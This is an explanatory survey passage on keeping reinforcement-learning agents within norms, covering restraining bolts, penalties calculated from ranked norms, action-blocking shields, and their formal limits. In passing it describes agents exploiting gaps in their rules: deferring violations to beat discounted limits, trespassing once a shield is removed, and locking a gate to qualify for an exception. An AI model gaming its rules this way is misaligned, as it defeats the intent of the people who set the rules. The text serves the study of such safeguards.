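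The agent in this example averages one leak per 1,000 replies, or one per task. Another agent might have a fault that affects one task in 1,000 and makes it leak in all 1,000 replies of that task. It also averages one leak per task, but 99.9% of its tasks are clean, compared with 37% for the first agent. A limit on expected cost can't distinguish the two agents, because their expected costs are equal.

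A low limit does say something about individual runs. If $N$ is the number of violations in a run, then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$$

If runs average at most 0.01 violations, at most 1% of them contain a violation, but a limit of 1 on the average allows a violation in every run.

Discounting weakens even this guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 adds $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, to the discounted cost. An agent that commits one violation at step 500 of every run would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost.

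### Ranking norms and calculating the penalties

Restraining bolts attach rewards or penalties to logical rules. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) showed only that an agent can learn to conform "as much as possible" to rules about features of the world that it doesn't observe. The later normative version penalized violations, but its designers chose the penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) instead calculate the penalties from a ranking of the norms, and call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt.

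Each norm becomes a separate objective. Let $v_i$ be 1 when the agent violates norm $i$ and 0 otherwise. The agent learns one Q-function for each norm and one for the task, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. For a policy $\pi$ starting in state $s$, the expected discounted count of violations of norm $i$ is

$$V_i^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t v_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

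#### When norms don't conflict

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms at once, then some policy minimizes $V_i$ for every norm from every state. This policy takes one of those shared best actions in each state.

The theorem concerns the discounted count of violations, which can be lower for a policy that commits more violations but commits them later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations 10 and 11 steps from now count as $0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66$. A policy that minimizes the discounted count would choose the two later violations.

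#### When norms conflict

Suppose the courier must keep out of the garden and also deliver within 7 steps. The garden route takes 6 steps, the yard 8 and the road 10, so no route satisfies both norms. The designer has to rank the norms. The method then compares policies in lexicographic order, starting with the violation count for the top norm. Neufeld and colleagues prove that there is always at least one best policy under this order.

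To find penalties that produce this policy, the method first uses convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that finds the policies that are optimal for some choice of penalties. Linear programming then finds the smallest penalties under which the desired policy beats every alternative by at least a margin $\epsilon$. If the garden norm ranks above the deadline, the yard must beat the garden:

$$12 - r_{\text{deadline}} \;\ge\; 14 - r_{\text{garden}} + \epsilon$$

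With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the garden penalty must exceed the deadline penalty by at least 2.1. If the deadline ranks first, the garden route is correct, and equal penalties are enough.

The final theorem states that every policy optimal under the calculated penalties respects the ranking. This is compatible with the earlier result that, in general, no finite penalty gives a norm absolute priority. A fixed environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the differences between them can't become arbitrarily small.

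#### What the guarantee needs

In a summary for general readers, AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld attach the condition that the agent "learns optimal behaviour". The condition matters because the method picks the smallest sufficient penalties. In the courier example, these make the yard worth only 0.1 more than the garden, so a courier that overestimates the garden by 0.06 and underestimates the yard by 0.06 trespasses. A designer could use a larger margin, but the theorem gives no limit on violations by a nearly optimal policy. Value iteration also requires the probability that each action leads to each state, although the agent afterwards learns by trial and error.

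The experiments use the game in which a merchant carries wood and ore to market.

| Norms | Calculated penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first); avoid dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed the dangerous area it couldn't avoid, then stayed out of a second one that led to more goods |
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | Gave up its goods in the first area and avoided the second |
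| Do not cut wood; from step 15, cutting is allowed when carrying none | 88.1, with a refund of 88.1 for the exception | Left the first tree alone, cut wood at the second, then stopped cutting |

In the first row, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. A penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by violating the norm, so its size doesn't show how much the norm matters. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. The second row repeats an earlier experiment that used hand-set penalties of 5 and 120, well above the calculated minimum.

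The third row shows a norm changing during a run. Because each norm has its own Q-function, the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent. However, the stored values still describe the policy that the agent learned with the old weights, so the adjusted choices may not be the best under the new norms.

These runs show that the method can produce the intended routes on a small map, but they don't measure how often training fails. Calculating the two penalties in the first row took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, which made the calculation infeasible for the larger Pac-Man maze. For that maze, Neufeld and colleagues searched for good penalties by training and testing agents, and the theorem no longer applied. Under the ban on eating ghosts,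 the most compliant agents, which learned from images of the game, still ate about 1 ghost per 1,000 games. The same search on the merchant game found different penalties but led to the same policy.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a separate component that stops an agent from taking forbidden actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

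1. Write the rule as an automaton that enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule.
2. Build a simplified model of everything the environment might do after each action.
3. Find the set $W$ of states from which the agent can avoid the error state, whatever the environment does.
4. Permit an action only if every possible next state is in $W$.

Every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into $W$. An agent that starts in $W$ therefore never breaks the rule, provided the model includes everything that can really happen. This holds for any policy and in every run, both during and after training.

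The third step makes the shield block actions that could lead to a violation later. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to 100 before the valve can close, so the shield keeps the valve shut whenever the level is above 93.

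A filter that checks only the next action would miss such cases. If a one-way alley leads only into the garden, the courier breaks no rule by entering the alley but then has no compliant way out. The normative supervisor in Pac-Man works one move at a time. When no compliant move exists, it chooses a "lesser evil", as Neufeld explains in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023).

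A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training. Suppose the courier tries to enter the garden, the shield sends it to the yard, and the courier attributes the yard's return to its original choice. The courier learns that heading for the garden earns a high return, so without the shield it will trespass. Penalizing the blocked choice helps but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it.

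#### Allowing a small risk

An absolute ban blocks any action that has any chance of leading to a violation, which can leave the agent with few permitted actions. A common alternative, the δ-shield, permits an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a set factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and the overall limit is 10%. If one action raises the risk from 4% to 8% and the next raises it from 8% to 16%, the shield permits both, even though the risk then exceeds the limit.

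*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose roadworks send the courier to the west or east side of the garden with equal probability, and the limit on trespassing is 50%. A courier that trespasses on only one side meets the limit, but one that trespasses on both sides breaks the norm every time. When a courier arrives on one side, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the other. If the shield permits trespass on both sides, a courier that trespasses on both can exceed the limit. If it blocks trespass on either side, it interferes with a courier that trespasses only on that side and so meets the limit.

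A shield can still guarantee the limit by assuming the worst about what it can't see. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, such shields permitted the same actions as an absolute ban. The researchers also built shields from logs of past behaviour, which keep the guarantee and permit more actions as the logs grow, but may need very large logs.

#### When the test is learned

If the shield relies on a classifier trained on synthetic violations, the proof shows only that the courier avoids what the classifier flags. The shield has the classifier's blind spots, such as the greenhouse. Unlike the exact version, it can also leave the courier with no permitted action.

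Two methods recover part of the guarantee for agents that perceive the world imperfectly. *Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible states, such as "yard or edge of lawn", that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. If each set has a 95% chance of containing the true state, the chance that all of them do in a run of 100 independent observations is only 0.6%. The guarantee for one step therefore doesn't extend to the whole run, although a set that omits the true state doesn't always lead to a violation.

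*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled data to estimate a range for each perception error rate. If the true error rates lie within those ranges, every action the shield permits meets a stated minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps. The approach improved safety over earlier methods in four case studies.

Both methods deal with uncertainty about the agent's situation, and a developer could treat uncertainty about whether an action is a violation in a similar way. But the probabilities would again come from sample data, so if the sample contains only generated lawn crossings, the resulting guarantee would not cover the greenhouse.

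### From the formal rule to the intended norm

Shields usually take their rules in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "until". Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this logic can't express an obligation directly. Suppose a formula $O$ meant "the courier must stay out of the garden" and was true of exactly the trajectories that comply. Its negation would mean "the courier need not stay out", which is a permission. No trajectory can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every trajectory. Both $O$ and its negation would then be true of a compliant trajectory, which is a contradiction.

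The logic can still describe which trajectories comply, using $G$ for "always":

$$G(\neg\text{garden})$$

This is enough for a shield, but the designer has to write every exception into the formula, such as "unless the owner has invited the courier". Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that automatically translates a set of formal norms, including their exceptions, into a formula. They prove the translation correct when the norms depend only on facts that the state labels record or define. The basic version can't handle norms about actions. For example, a ban on drinking while driving depends on what the driver does next, which the label "driving" doesn't show. An extended version handles actions, but imperfectly, and contrary-to-duty obligations remain a problem.

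No theorem shows that the formal norms are the ones people meant. Suppose the customer says "keep out of the garden" to protect newly planted grass, and the developer draws the boundary along the fence. The rule then forbids crossing the paved terrace inside the fence but permits crossing the newly planted verge outside it. Even a perfect shield, which would enforce this boundary on every trip, would not stop the courier from ruining the verge. A courier that locks the yard gate to qualify for an exception also complies with the rule as written.

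The developer can look for such mistakes by generating borderline cases and asking the customer to judge them. A single disagreement would show that the rule or its labels need correcting. If the customer judged 50 independent cases and agreed with the rule on all of them, the developer could be 95% confident that the customer would disagree on at most about 6% of cases from the same generator.
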